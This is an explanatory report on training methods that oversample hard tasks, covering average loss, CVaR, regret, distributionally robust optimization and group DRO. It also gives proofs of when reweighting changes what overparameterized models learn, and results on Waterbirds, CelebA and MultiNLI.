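# Oversampling the hardest training tasks and its effects on average behavior and generalization

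## What it means to train more on hard tasks

Machine learning methods that oversample hard tasks train more on the tasks where a model currently does worst. They sample these tasks more often, or give them more weight, than the tasks' share of real use would justify. A task is any unit that training can sample, such as a labeled image, a prompt for a language model, a driving scene or a whole simulated environment. It is hard if the current model has high loss (a measure of error) or low reward (a measure of success) on it. Oversampling is usually meant to prevent rare but serious failures, though a common worry is that it also changes how the model handles ordinary tasks.

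In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) illustrate a possible trade-off with driving. They imagine two policies (rules an agent uses to choose actions) on roads that differ in weather and traffic. One policy earns more reward on average, while the other does better on the dangerous roads. In their view, an agent should drive safely on every kind of road, even if that makes it more cautious than necessary on some. Whether better driving on the dangerous roads justifies a lower average reward is a value judgment. How much the average drops, if it drops at all, depends on the model and on why the hard tasks are hard.

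### Training weights are a choice

Every training procedure needs a rule for how much each task counts. The default is to count each collected example once, so each kind of task is weighted by its share of the data. This default is still a choice. The collected data seldom match the proportions of tasks in real use, and even when they do, a developer may care more about some errors than others.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, connect the choice of training environments to the old problem in decision theory of how to act without knowing the probabilities of the possible situations. Sampling all environments uniformly corresponds to Laplace's principle of treating possibilities as equally likely when their probabilities are unknown. Preparing for the worst environment corresponds to Wald's maximin rule.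 Savage proposed a third rule, which is to minimize the largest regret, where regret is the difference between a result and the best possible result in the same situation.

### Average loss, worst-case loss, CVaR and regret

Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on task i of a model with parameters θ, and pᵢ for the share of task i in the training data as collected. The average loss is then

average loss(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

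Average-loss training looks for the θ that makes this sum smallest. The literature calls it empirical risk minimization (ERM). The worst-case loss ignores the shares:

worst-case loss(θ) = maxᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

Minimax training chooses the θ that minimizes this maximum. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) point out in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* that a bound on the worst case is a stronger guarantee than a bound on the average, since the maximum is never below the average. If a model misclassifies one of 1,000 examples, its average error is 0.001 but its worst-case error is 1.

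Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two. It is the average loss over the worst share α of tasks, so α = 1 gives the plain average and α near 0 gives the single worst case. The measure comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to minimize it for a portfolio of investments. They state it with a confidence level β, commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and the worst share α is 1 − β. An equivalent formula, which Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, use for training, makes the link to oversampling plain:

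CVaR(α, θ) = max over q of Σᵢ qᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), where the weights qᵢ sum to 1 and no qᵢ exceeds pᵢ/α.

An opponent may shift weight toward the tasks with the highest loss, but may multiply any task's weight by at most 1/α. With α = 0.1, no task can count for more than ten times its original share. This is a case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains for the worst distribution in a chosen set rather than only for the observed one. If the set is instead all mixtures of predefined groups, the method is called group DRO.

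Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on eight of ten equally common tasks, 0.6 on the ninth and 1.0 on the tenth. The average loss is 0.24. CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.8, the mean of the two highest losses. The worst-case loss is 1.0. For an agent that earns reward, higher values are better, so CVaR averages over the tasks with the lowest returns (a return is the total reward from a task).

All three measures take the loss at face value. Suppose now that the tenth task is close to pure chance and that no model could bring its loss below 0.95, while a better model could bring the ninth to zero. Regret takes account of this. It subtracts the best achievable loss:

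regretᵢ(θ) = ℓᵢ(θ) − min over θ′ of ℓᵢ(θ′).

The tenth task has a regret of 0.05 and the ninth a regret of 0.6, so their order of priority reverses. For an agent, regret is the best return any policy could earn on the task minus the return the current policy earns. Some papers, including *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023), use the name "excess risk" instead because "regret" has another meaning in online learning.

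Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example of how minimizing the largest regret differs from minimizing the largest loss. A model must predict a number, its loss is the squared error, and it can only answer 0.3 or 0.6. In the first task the number is always 0.1. In the second it is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so even the ideal answer, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. Answering 0.3 gives a loss of 0.04 on the first task and 0.29 on the second, while answering 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Minimax training therefore chooses 0.6, which lowers the loss on the random task by 0.03 but raises it on the predictable task by 0.21. Minimizing the largest regret leads to 0.3.

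Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge that regret is not always the better criterion. In their example, one model has losses of 0.5 on the first task and 0.9 on the second, while another has losses of slightly above 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. A third model is perfect on the first task but very poor on the second. Because of the third model, the other two both have a large regret on the first task, and the regret criterion selects the first model for a negligible gain on that task, despite its loss of 0.9 on the second. Minimax training selects the second model, which most people would prefer.

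### Four reasons why a task is hard

A high loss can have different causes, and the loss alone does not show which one applies. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, argue that "hardness" remains ill-defined and that methods meant to find hard examples find different things. Four causes of high loss matter most for the effects of oversampling.

**The task is rare.** If a kind of task makes up one part in a thousand of the data, fitting it barely lowers the average loss, so the model may never fit it. Seedat and colleagues distinguish atypical examples, which are valid but lie in the tail of the real data distribution, from outliers, which come from outside it. They suggest that a developer may need to gather more atypical examples and should consider filtering out outliers.

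**If the task is learnable but not yet learned**, more training on it works. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) offers this explanation for why hard problems help in the reinforcement learning of language models: the model soon solves the easy problems every time and then learns nothing more from them, while hard ones keep producing a mix of successes and failures to learn from.

**The task conflicts with other tasks.** The model could do well on it, but only by getting worse at other tasks. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) studies models in which all tasks share one module and each task has its own small output module. If the shared module is too small, the tasks can interfere destructively.

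**Some tasks are hard because they are impossible or mislabeled.** Giving them more weight will not help, because there is nothing correct to learn. Wu and colleagues consider two tasks with the same underlying rule, one of which has noisy labels, and show that it is better to put more weight on the clean one. Weighting tasks by their loss would do the reverse, since the noisy task has the higher loss.

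Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, measured how much the cause of difficulty can matter. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and at each step used only the tenth of a large random batch that had the highest loss. With the original labels, accuracy ended at 90%, against 87% for uniform sampling. When they switched the labels of about 10% of the images at random, the same rule selected the mislabeled images and accuracy ended at 28%, against 85% for uniform sampling. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the rule did worse than uniform sampling even with the original labels, 42% to 54%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, also found that emphasizing high-loss examples does badly when data are noisy or corrupted.

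The border between "not yet learned" and "impossible" depends on the model. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) define a separate hard set for each language model they train, made up of the problems that model failed on all 16 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. Training on problems that are too hard can even harm small models. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of the fourth-level problems in a mathematics benchmark when trained only on the three easier levels, but 24.9% when trained on all five.

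### Ways to put more weight on hard tasks

The simplest way to train more on hard tasks is fixed reweighting, where the developer chooses a weight for each task before training and minimizes the weighted sum of the losses. Drawing a task three times as often has the same expected effect on a training step as multiplying its loss by three. Some methods draw high-loss examples more often but then scale down their contribution to compensate. This makes training less noisy but doesn't change the objective, so this report doesn't count it as oversampling.

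Adaptive resampling changes the weights as the model's errors change. In the algorithm of Curi and colleagues, a sampler starts by drawing all examples equally often. After each training step, it raises the weight of the example just used according to its loss. Training therefore starts close to the plain average and moves toward CVaR. Greenberg and colleagues compare two versions of the idea for agents. One runs a batch of tasks and learns only from the worst share α, which discards most of the data. The other learns which tasks tend to yield low returns and draws those more often, which can make it up to 1/α times as data-efficient.

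Some methods go further and use a second program, called an adversary, to generate the tasks. Dennis and colleagues note that in maze navigation, an adversary rewarded for making the agent fail can build mazes whose goal is unreachable. They instead reward the adversary for regret, which they estimate by letting another agent attempt the same maze. If neither agent can reach the goal, the adversary gets no reward. Adversarial training is a related method that alters existing inputs until the current model fails on them.

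The last way is to filter out easy tasks, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) combines this with reweighting by discarding the low-loss problems within each data source and then sampling more from the more difficult sources. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) varies the share of hard examples in training a model to translate with prescribed terms, while keeping the amount of training data fixed. The model got 78.7% of the terms right when trained with no hard examples and 89.9% when trained with only hard ones. A mixture with a quarter of hard examples produced 71% of that gain. General translation quality was lowest with no hard examples and varied little among the mixtures that contained them.

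### A model with one setting, and a model with two

A toy model shows why emphasizing hard tasks has a downside in some cases but not in others. The model has a single adjustable number t. Easy tasks make up 90% of use and have loss t², which is lowest at t = 0. Hard tasks make up the other 10% and have loss (1 − t)², which is lowest at t = 1. Training that gives hard tasks a weight of w minimizes (1 − w)t² + w(1 − t)², which is lowest at t = w.

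| Weight on hard tasks | Setting t | Easy loss | Hard loss | Average loss in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (average-loss training) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 (same result as minimax) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 (easy tasks filtered out) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Average loss in real use equals 0.09 + (w − 0.1)². Doubling the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the hard loss by 0.17 and raises the average by only 0.01. Each further increase of the same size raises the average by more. Minimax training equalizes the two losses at 0.25, which nearly triples the average. CVaR with α = 1/3 allows the hard tasks at most three times their share, which corresponds to the row with weight 0.3. Past a weight of 0.5, the easy tasks become the worst case, so adding more weight to the hard tasks raises the worst-case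 loss.

If every hard task also has an unavoidable loss of 0.5, as noisy labels might cause, average-loss training still gives t = 0.1, because adding a constant does not move the minimum. Minimax training moves from t = 0.5 to t = 0.75, where both losses are 0.5625. This raises the loss on easy tasks because of noise that no value of t can remove. Minimizing the largest regret still gives t = 0.5.

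This analysis assumes that the model must use one number for both kinds of task. If the model can instead recognize which kind it faces, it can choose 0 for the easy tasks and 1 for the hard ones. In the version without noise, both losses then reach zero. Any positive weights give this same optimum, though they can still affect how fast training reaches it. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler state more generally that if some model has zero loss on every example, average-loss and minimax training have the same solutions.

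Much of the evidence on oversampling depends on which of these two models a real system resembles, and that depends partly on the system's capacity. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, proves that if unrelated tasks share a representation of fixed size, adding tasks must eventually reduce the information the representation carries about some of them. Giving each task separate capacity relaxes that limit. Larger networks also showed less interference in the image-recognition experiments of *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021), with diminishing benefit as they grew. In the linear models of Wu and colleagues, however, tasks can stop helping one another when the shared module is large enough to hold every task's own solution, and this separation hurts a task that has few examples.

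The effect of changing the objective also depends on how the model is trained. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained large classifiers that could fit almost every training example, which left both average-loss training and group DRO with almost nothing to improve on the training data. These classifiers still made many errors on new examples from the rarer groups. When the researchers stopped training early or heavily penalized large parameters, the models could no longer fit every training example, and the choice of objective mattered again.

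## Proofs about when reweighting changes what a model learns

DRO methods influence a model only through the weights they put on tasks during training. Proofs about reweighting that allow the weights to change during training therefore also apply to DRO. The weights help determine which solution training reaches when a model is too small to fit all its training data. If the model is overparameterized, meaning it can fit every training example, the weights often change only how quickly training reaches the same solution.

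### How DRO turns into reweighting

The earlier formula for CVaR, a maximum over weights qᵢ that cannot exceed pᵢ/α, is its dual form. To reach the maximum, we give the highest-loss task the largest permitted weight, then do the same for the next highest, and so on until the weights sum to 1. In the earlier example of ten equally common tasks, one has a loss of 1.0, one has 0.6 and eight have 0.1. With α = 0.2, the two hardest tasks get a weight of 0.5 each and the others get nothing. With α = 0.25, the two hardest get 0.4 each, the remaining 0.2 goes to the tasks with a loss of 0.1, and CVaR is 0.66.

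A second formula, the one Rockafellar and Uryasev used for portfolios, gives the same number without a search over weights:

CVaR(α, θ) = min over c of [ c + (1/α) Σᵢ pᵢ max(ℓᵢ(θ) − c, 0) ].

The derivation uses the fact that the weights sum to 1, so Σᵢ qᵢℓᵢ equals c + Σᵢ qᵢ(ℓᵢ − c) for any c. If we then drop that constraint, the second expression is largest when every task whose loss exceeds c gets the full weight pᵢ/α and the rest get none. This maximum is never below CVaR, and it equals CVaR when c is the loss at the edge of the worst share α. In the example with α = 0.2, c = 0.6 gives 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8, as before.

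Each training step moves the parameters opposite to the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of a DRO objective is Σᵢ qᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ), where the qᵢ are the worst-case weights for the current model, provided those weights are unique. A step of DRO is therefore a step of average-loss training on reweighted data, after which the weights may change.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, call every method of this form "generalized reweighting". The term covers fixed weights, CVaR and group DRO, which repeatedly multiplies each group's weight by an exponential function of the group's loss. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, derive both CVaR and group DRO as special cases of a single DRO problem.

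### The statistical price of a small α

CVaR learns from only a share α of the data at any moment, which makes it noisier than the average loss. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues, 2023) quotes a standard bound for the average loss, under which, with high probability, a model's expected loss on new data exceeds its training loss by at most a multiple of √(variance/n) plus a smaller term, where n is the number of training examples.

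The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the sampling error for CVaR. In the second formula, each task contributes max(ℓᵢ − c, 0)/α. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of them exceeds c, the variance of this contribution is at most 1/α. For a fixed c, the error shrinks like √(1/(αn)), as if there were only αn examples. With 10,000 tasks and α = 0.01, the CVaR estimate is about as uncertain as an average over 100 tasks.

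Those few examples may also be unrepresentative. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, trained a small network to predict reoffending from 5,049 records in the COMPAS dataset. CVaR training did worse than average-loss training on both average and worst-group accuracy, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. Zhai then removed the 1,000 training records with the highest loss under average-loss training, in five rounds of 200. CVaR training was then stable and did better than average-loss training. Zhai acknowledges that some of the removed records may have been valid but difficult.

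Very mild reweighting can have the opposite effect on noise. Kumar and colleagues note that if the set of distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/n, DRO approximately minimizes the average loss plus a multiple of √(variance/n). This penalizes models whose losses vary widely and can improve average loss on new data. DRO protects the tail only when the set stays large as n grows.

### When a fixed reweighting gives the same solution

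If every step of DRO is a step on reweighted data, a single well-chosen set of weights might lead to the same model. Słowik and Bottou (2022) prove something close to this in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*. Suppose there are finitely many groups with differentiable average losses, and a model is at a local minimum of the DRO objective, so that no small change lowers the worst group's loss. Then the model is a stationary point for some fixed mixture of the groups, meaning that the gradient of the mixture's average loss is zero.

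The proof is by contradiction. If no mixture of the groups' gradients were zero, some direction would lower every group's loss at once. A small move in that direction would lower the worst loss too, so the model could not have been at a local minimum.

In the earlier one-number model, easy tasks had loss t² and hard tasks had loss (1 − t)², and minimax training gave t = 0.5. The gradients there are 1 and −1, which cancel under equal weights. Adding an unavoidable loss of 0.5 to the hard tasks moved the minimax solution to t = 0.75, where the gradients are 1.5 and −0.5. These cancel if the hard tasks get three quarters of the weight.

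The result extends to infinitely many distributions under smoothness and tightness conditions. Tightness roughly rules out distributions that spread out without limit, and images satisfy it because pixel values are bounded. Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse, that any local minimum of a mixture's average loss is a local minimum of a DRO problem that first subtracts a suitable constant from each group's loss. If the losses are convex, every stationary point is a global minimum, and the two kinds of training are exactly equivalent.

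Without convexity, the equivalence can fail. In Słowik and Bottou's example, two groups have losses tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), plus a tiny term that keeps w from growing without limit. The worst-case loss is lowest at w = 0, where both groups have a loss of about 0.76. The equally weighted average has a local maximum there, so average-loss training would move away from that point. At w = 2, for instance, one group's loss has risen to about 1.00 while the other's has fallen to about −0.76. Słowik and Bottou suspect such cases are rare in overparameterized networks, but they say this needs more evidence.

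So the right fixed weights often exist, but finding them may require solving the DRO problem first. The weights also depend on the constant subtracted from each group's loss. A group with unavoidably high loss, such as one with images from bad cameras, can dominate training. To prevent this, Słowik and Bottou recommend first training a separate model on each group and subtracting the best loss it achieves, so that DRO minimizes the largest regret. They see no point in using DRO if even the separate models perform unacceptably. In their example with a linear classifier, average-loss training classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO classified 83% and 82% correctly.

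In practice, the theorem is not very informative about a model that fits all its training data. If every training loss is close to zero, every group's gradient is typically close to zero too, so almost any mixture satisfies the theorem's conclusion.

### Byrd and Lipton's experiment

The theory of reweighting in overparameterized models began with an experiment in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018). Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes over the training data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

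The networks also came to agree on individual images. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is slightly uneven because Byrd and Lipton computed the first figure from a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting. When 5% of the training images were mislabeled, the network could still fit them all, and the weights still had almost no lasting effect.

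L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored part of the effect of reweighting, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Deleting some of one class's images shifted predictions toward the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse this.

### Why the weights drop out of linear regression

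Zhai and colleagues explain the disappearance of the weights first in the simplest case. A linear model multiplies each input x by its parameters θ and adds up the results, written ⟨θ, x⟩. It has more parameters than there are training examples, and its loss on example i is half the squared difference between its prediction and the target yᵢ. One step of training with weights qᵢ is

θ_new = θ − η Σᵢ qᵢ (⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

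where η is the step size. The expression in parentheses is a single number, the current error on example i. Each step therefore adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by some number. The weights change these numbers but cannot introduce a new direction. However the weights vary, the total movement from the starting point stays in the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

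Suppose the n training inputs are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. A point in their span is then determined by n numbers. Fitting all n examples exactly gives n equations in those numbers, and these equations have exactly one solution. If the training error goes to zero, the model must end at that solution, however the examples were weighted during training.

For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both targets are 3, and training starts from θ = (0, 0, 0). Many values of θ fit both examples, including (3, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2). Only (1, 1, 2) is a weighted sum of the inputs, so training ends there whether the examples are weighted equally or ten to one. The heavier weight only makes the model fit the first example sooner. Giving the second example a permanent weight of zero removes its equation, so training ends at (1.5, 0, 1.5) and the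 model predicts 1.5 for that example instead of 3. Filtering out easy tasks can therefore change the end point even where reweighting cannot.

The argument still holds only if the training error reaches zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that it does if the step size is small enough and every example's weight converges to a positive value. CVaR may not meet the second condition, since at each step it gives zero weight to tasks outside the fraction with the highest loss. But if CVaR training reaches zero error, it finds the same solution as unweighted training.

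The result held in an experiment that trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

### Wide networks and classification

The parameters of a very wide neural network can move so little during training that its output is almost a linear function of them, with the gradients at the starting point taking the place of a linear model's inputs. Zhai and colleagues use this approximation to extend the theorem to wide, fully connected networks trained with squared error. After long training, the difference between the predictions under generalized reweighting and under average-loss training shrinks to zero as the width grows, on both new inputs and the training data. The proof requires a small step size, a particular random initialization and linearly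 independent gradients.

Classification needs another argument because the usual losses never reach zero. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive for a correct answer and grows with the model's confidence. For large m, the loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)),

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as subtracting about 5.5 from the margin. Once a linear model classifies every example correctly, further training keeps increasing the margins without limit, and a fixed subtraction becomes negligible.

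This leaves the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights cannot move this boundary, because a weight of three is equivalent to including an example three times, and the copies are no closer to the boundary than the original.

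*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave the first formal account of Byrd and Lipton's observation. Zhai and colleagues extended the result for linear classifiers to weights that change during training, again provided that each weight converges to a positive value. Their method does not work for wide networks trained on the logistic loss without a regularization penalty, because the parameters keep growing and the linear approximation stops holding.

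### How strong a penalty has to be

A penalty on large parameter changes can change the solution because it stops the model from fitting the data exactly. Zhai and colleagues show that a weak penalty has very little effect. For very wide networks trained with squared error, if the penalized model still reaches a training loss below a small number ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized average-loss training by at most a multiple of √ε. For classification, they prove that the penalized network gives the same label as the maximum-margin solution wherever that solution is confident enough, and the required confidence falls as ε shrinks.

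A penalty therefore breaks the equivalence only if it makes the model fit its training data noticeably worse. In the test with six digits, the three methods still converged to the same parameters with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 10, they reached different parameters, and the training loss stayed above zero. This fits the earlier finding of Sagawa and colleagues that group DRO needed heavy penalties or early stopping. A strong penalty allows reweighting to change the learned model, but the theorem does not guarantee that the reweighted model will do better on the worst group.

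### Stopping before the weights fade

The equivalence concerns the end of training, so reweighting may still help if training stops earlier. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under average-loss training, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40, common from rare classes by step 150, and the two rare classes apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had learned all three distinctions more evenly by about step 70.

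In a simplified linear network, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the distinctions among common classes are √R times as strong, so the network learns them first. With R = 10, it takes about 3.2 times as long to learn to tell rare classes apart as common ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make these times equal. The weighted and unweighted networks still end at the same solution.

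Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy problems, but they doubt that it works in general. They cite large benchmark comparisons in which robust methods did not significantly beat average-loss training even with early stopping.

### Losses and models that keep the weights' effect

Wang and colleagues attribute the weights' vanishing effect to the loss function. They replace the exponential tail of the logistic loss with a polynomial one, such as 1/m for a large margin m. Multiplying this loss by a weight w gives w/m, which equals 1/(m/w). The weight now divides the margin instead of subtracting a constant from it, so its effect does not fade as margins grow. They prove for linear classifiers that the final boundary depends on the weights and gives heavily weighted examples larger margins.

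They also prove that this can improve accuracy. In their setting, the two classes form separate clusters in a very high-dimensional space, and one class is much more common in training, but both are equally common in testing. In some cases, as the amount of data and the dimension grow together, the new method's error goes to zero while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at one eighth or more. The weight has to grow with the cube of the imbalance, so a ratio of ten to one needs a weight of about 1,000.

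Wang and colleagues trained networks on real images until the networks classified every training example correctly. The reweighted polynomial loss beat the reweighted standard loss by as much as 9% on images of cats and dogs in a ten-to-one ratio and on a small subset of a celebrity face dataset. For the cats and dogs, they used a weight of about 32, which is that ratio raised to the power 3/2, because larger powers made training unstable. The advantage was less consistent when they stopped training early with both losses.

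Training fewer parameters also preserves the effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study a common shortcut in which developers retrain only the last layer of a large network. This layer often has fewer parameters than there are examples and cannot fit them all. For two bell-shaped classes and squared error, they derive the weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal:

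weight = r + (r − 1) δ / (2π − δ),

where π is the rare class's share of the data, r is the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. If π = 0.2, then r = 4, which is the textbook weight. With δ = 0.2 the formula gives 7. Once δ reaches 0.4, no finite weight equalizes the errors. In tests on photographs of faces, too, the best weight grew as the retraining data became scarcer. The influence of reweighting thus weakens gradually as a model approaches the capacity to fit everything.

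### Language models that see their data about once

Several assumptions of the equivalence theorem fail when developers pretrain large language models, typically for about one pass over a very large body of text. Training stops before the weights' effect has faded. The training loss cannot reach zero, because the same opening words can continue in many ways. Linear independence fails if there are more predictions to fit than parameters, as there usually are in pretraining. It is also uncertain whether the linear approximation for very wide networks describes these models.

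In a single pass, each batch is a new sample of text. Doubling the weight of one kind of text changes the average direction of every step, and there are no later passes to cancel the effect. The closest case in Stromberg and colleagues' theory is the limit as δ goes to zero, where the textbook weights are exactly right. Their proof covers a linear classifier with two classes, so it supports the comparison only by analogy.

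Weights that change what a model learns do not necessarily harm its performance on ordinary tasks. A network that can treat hard and easy tasks separately, like the earlier model with two settings, may have the same best solution under any positive weights. If it trains for only one pass, however, it may stop well short of that solution, and the weights then influence which tasks it has learned by the end of training.

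Fine-tuning on a small dataset comes closer to the theorem's conditions, because the model sees each example several times, but it may still end long before the effect of the weights fades. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize whether two sentences had the same meaning. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

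## Experiments on classifiers and pretraining text with known groups

The proofs about reweighting concern what a model learns from its training data, not whether extra weight on a hard group improves results on new data. Researchers have studied the latter most often with classifiers whose training examples have group labels. In these studies, a hard group is one on which the model has low accuracy, and the main measure is worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Developers have also used group DRO to choose the mixture of text for pretraining language models, with less consistent results.

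### Spurious correlations

Many hard groups exist because of a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for most training examples but does not determine the right answer. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds (such as gulls and pelicans) appear in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in front of a forest. A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of bird apart would label 95% of the training images correctly if it used only the background, but it would mislabel every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

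The training set has 4,795 images. Of these, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land. The test set puts half of each kind of bird on each background, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their share of the training set when they compute average accuracy, so the average reflects performance on data where the background nearly always matches the bird.

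Their other two datasets contain correlations that nobody planted. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the classifier must recognize blond hair. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 images. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never", the pair is a contradiction 76% of the time, against 30% otherwise. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word and follows from the first.

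### The group DRO algorithm

Group DRO needs group labels during training but not afterwards. Sagawa and colleagues give each group g a weight q_g, with all weights summing to 1, and update the weights and the model together. One step works as follows:

1. Choose a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the current model's loss ℓ on that example.
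3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a small step size.
4. Divide all weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Change the model's parameters by −η_θ q_g ∇ℓ, which is an ordinary training step scaled by the group's weight.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, apply the same rule to all groups at once. If L_g is the loss of group g, then

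new q_g = q_g exp(η_q L_g) / Σₕ qₕ exp(η_q Lₕ).

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and η_q is 0.1. The harder group has 52.5% of the weight after one step, 73% after ten steps and over 99% after fifty. Normally the extra weight lowers the harder group's loss, and the weights stop moving once the losses are equal. If the loss does not fall, the weight keeps growing, because group DRO, unlike CVaR, does not cap the weights.

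Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which prioritized the group with the highest loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. They prove that with convex losses, their gradual update approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof does not cover their experiments because neural networks do not have convex losses. Their algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time. Some later reinforcement learning work applies the same kind of update to groups of problems sorted by difficulty.

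### Results on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, on the two image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI. They compared group DRO with average-loss training (ERM) under three regimes: standard settings with long training, a much stronger L2 penalty, and early stopping after one pass over the images or three over the text. All figures are test accuracies in percent.

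| Regime | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
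| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, as the equivalence theorem suggests. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO did 16.9 points better on the worst group, even though both methods classified every training image correctly.

Under the strong penalty or early stopping, the network cannot fit all the training data, and average-loss training leaves it less accurate on the rare group. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the network classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly after average-loss training, compared with 97.5% after group DRO. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

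The CelebA result of 88.3% against 25.0% overstates the benefit, because early stopping also hurt average-loss training, which reached 41.1% when run for longer. In a further, fairer test, Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopping times for each method and chose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. They also included a simpler method that samples every group equally often throughout training.

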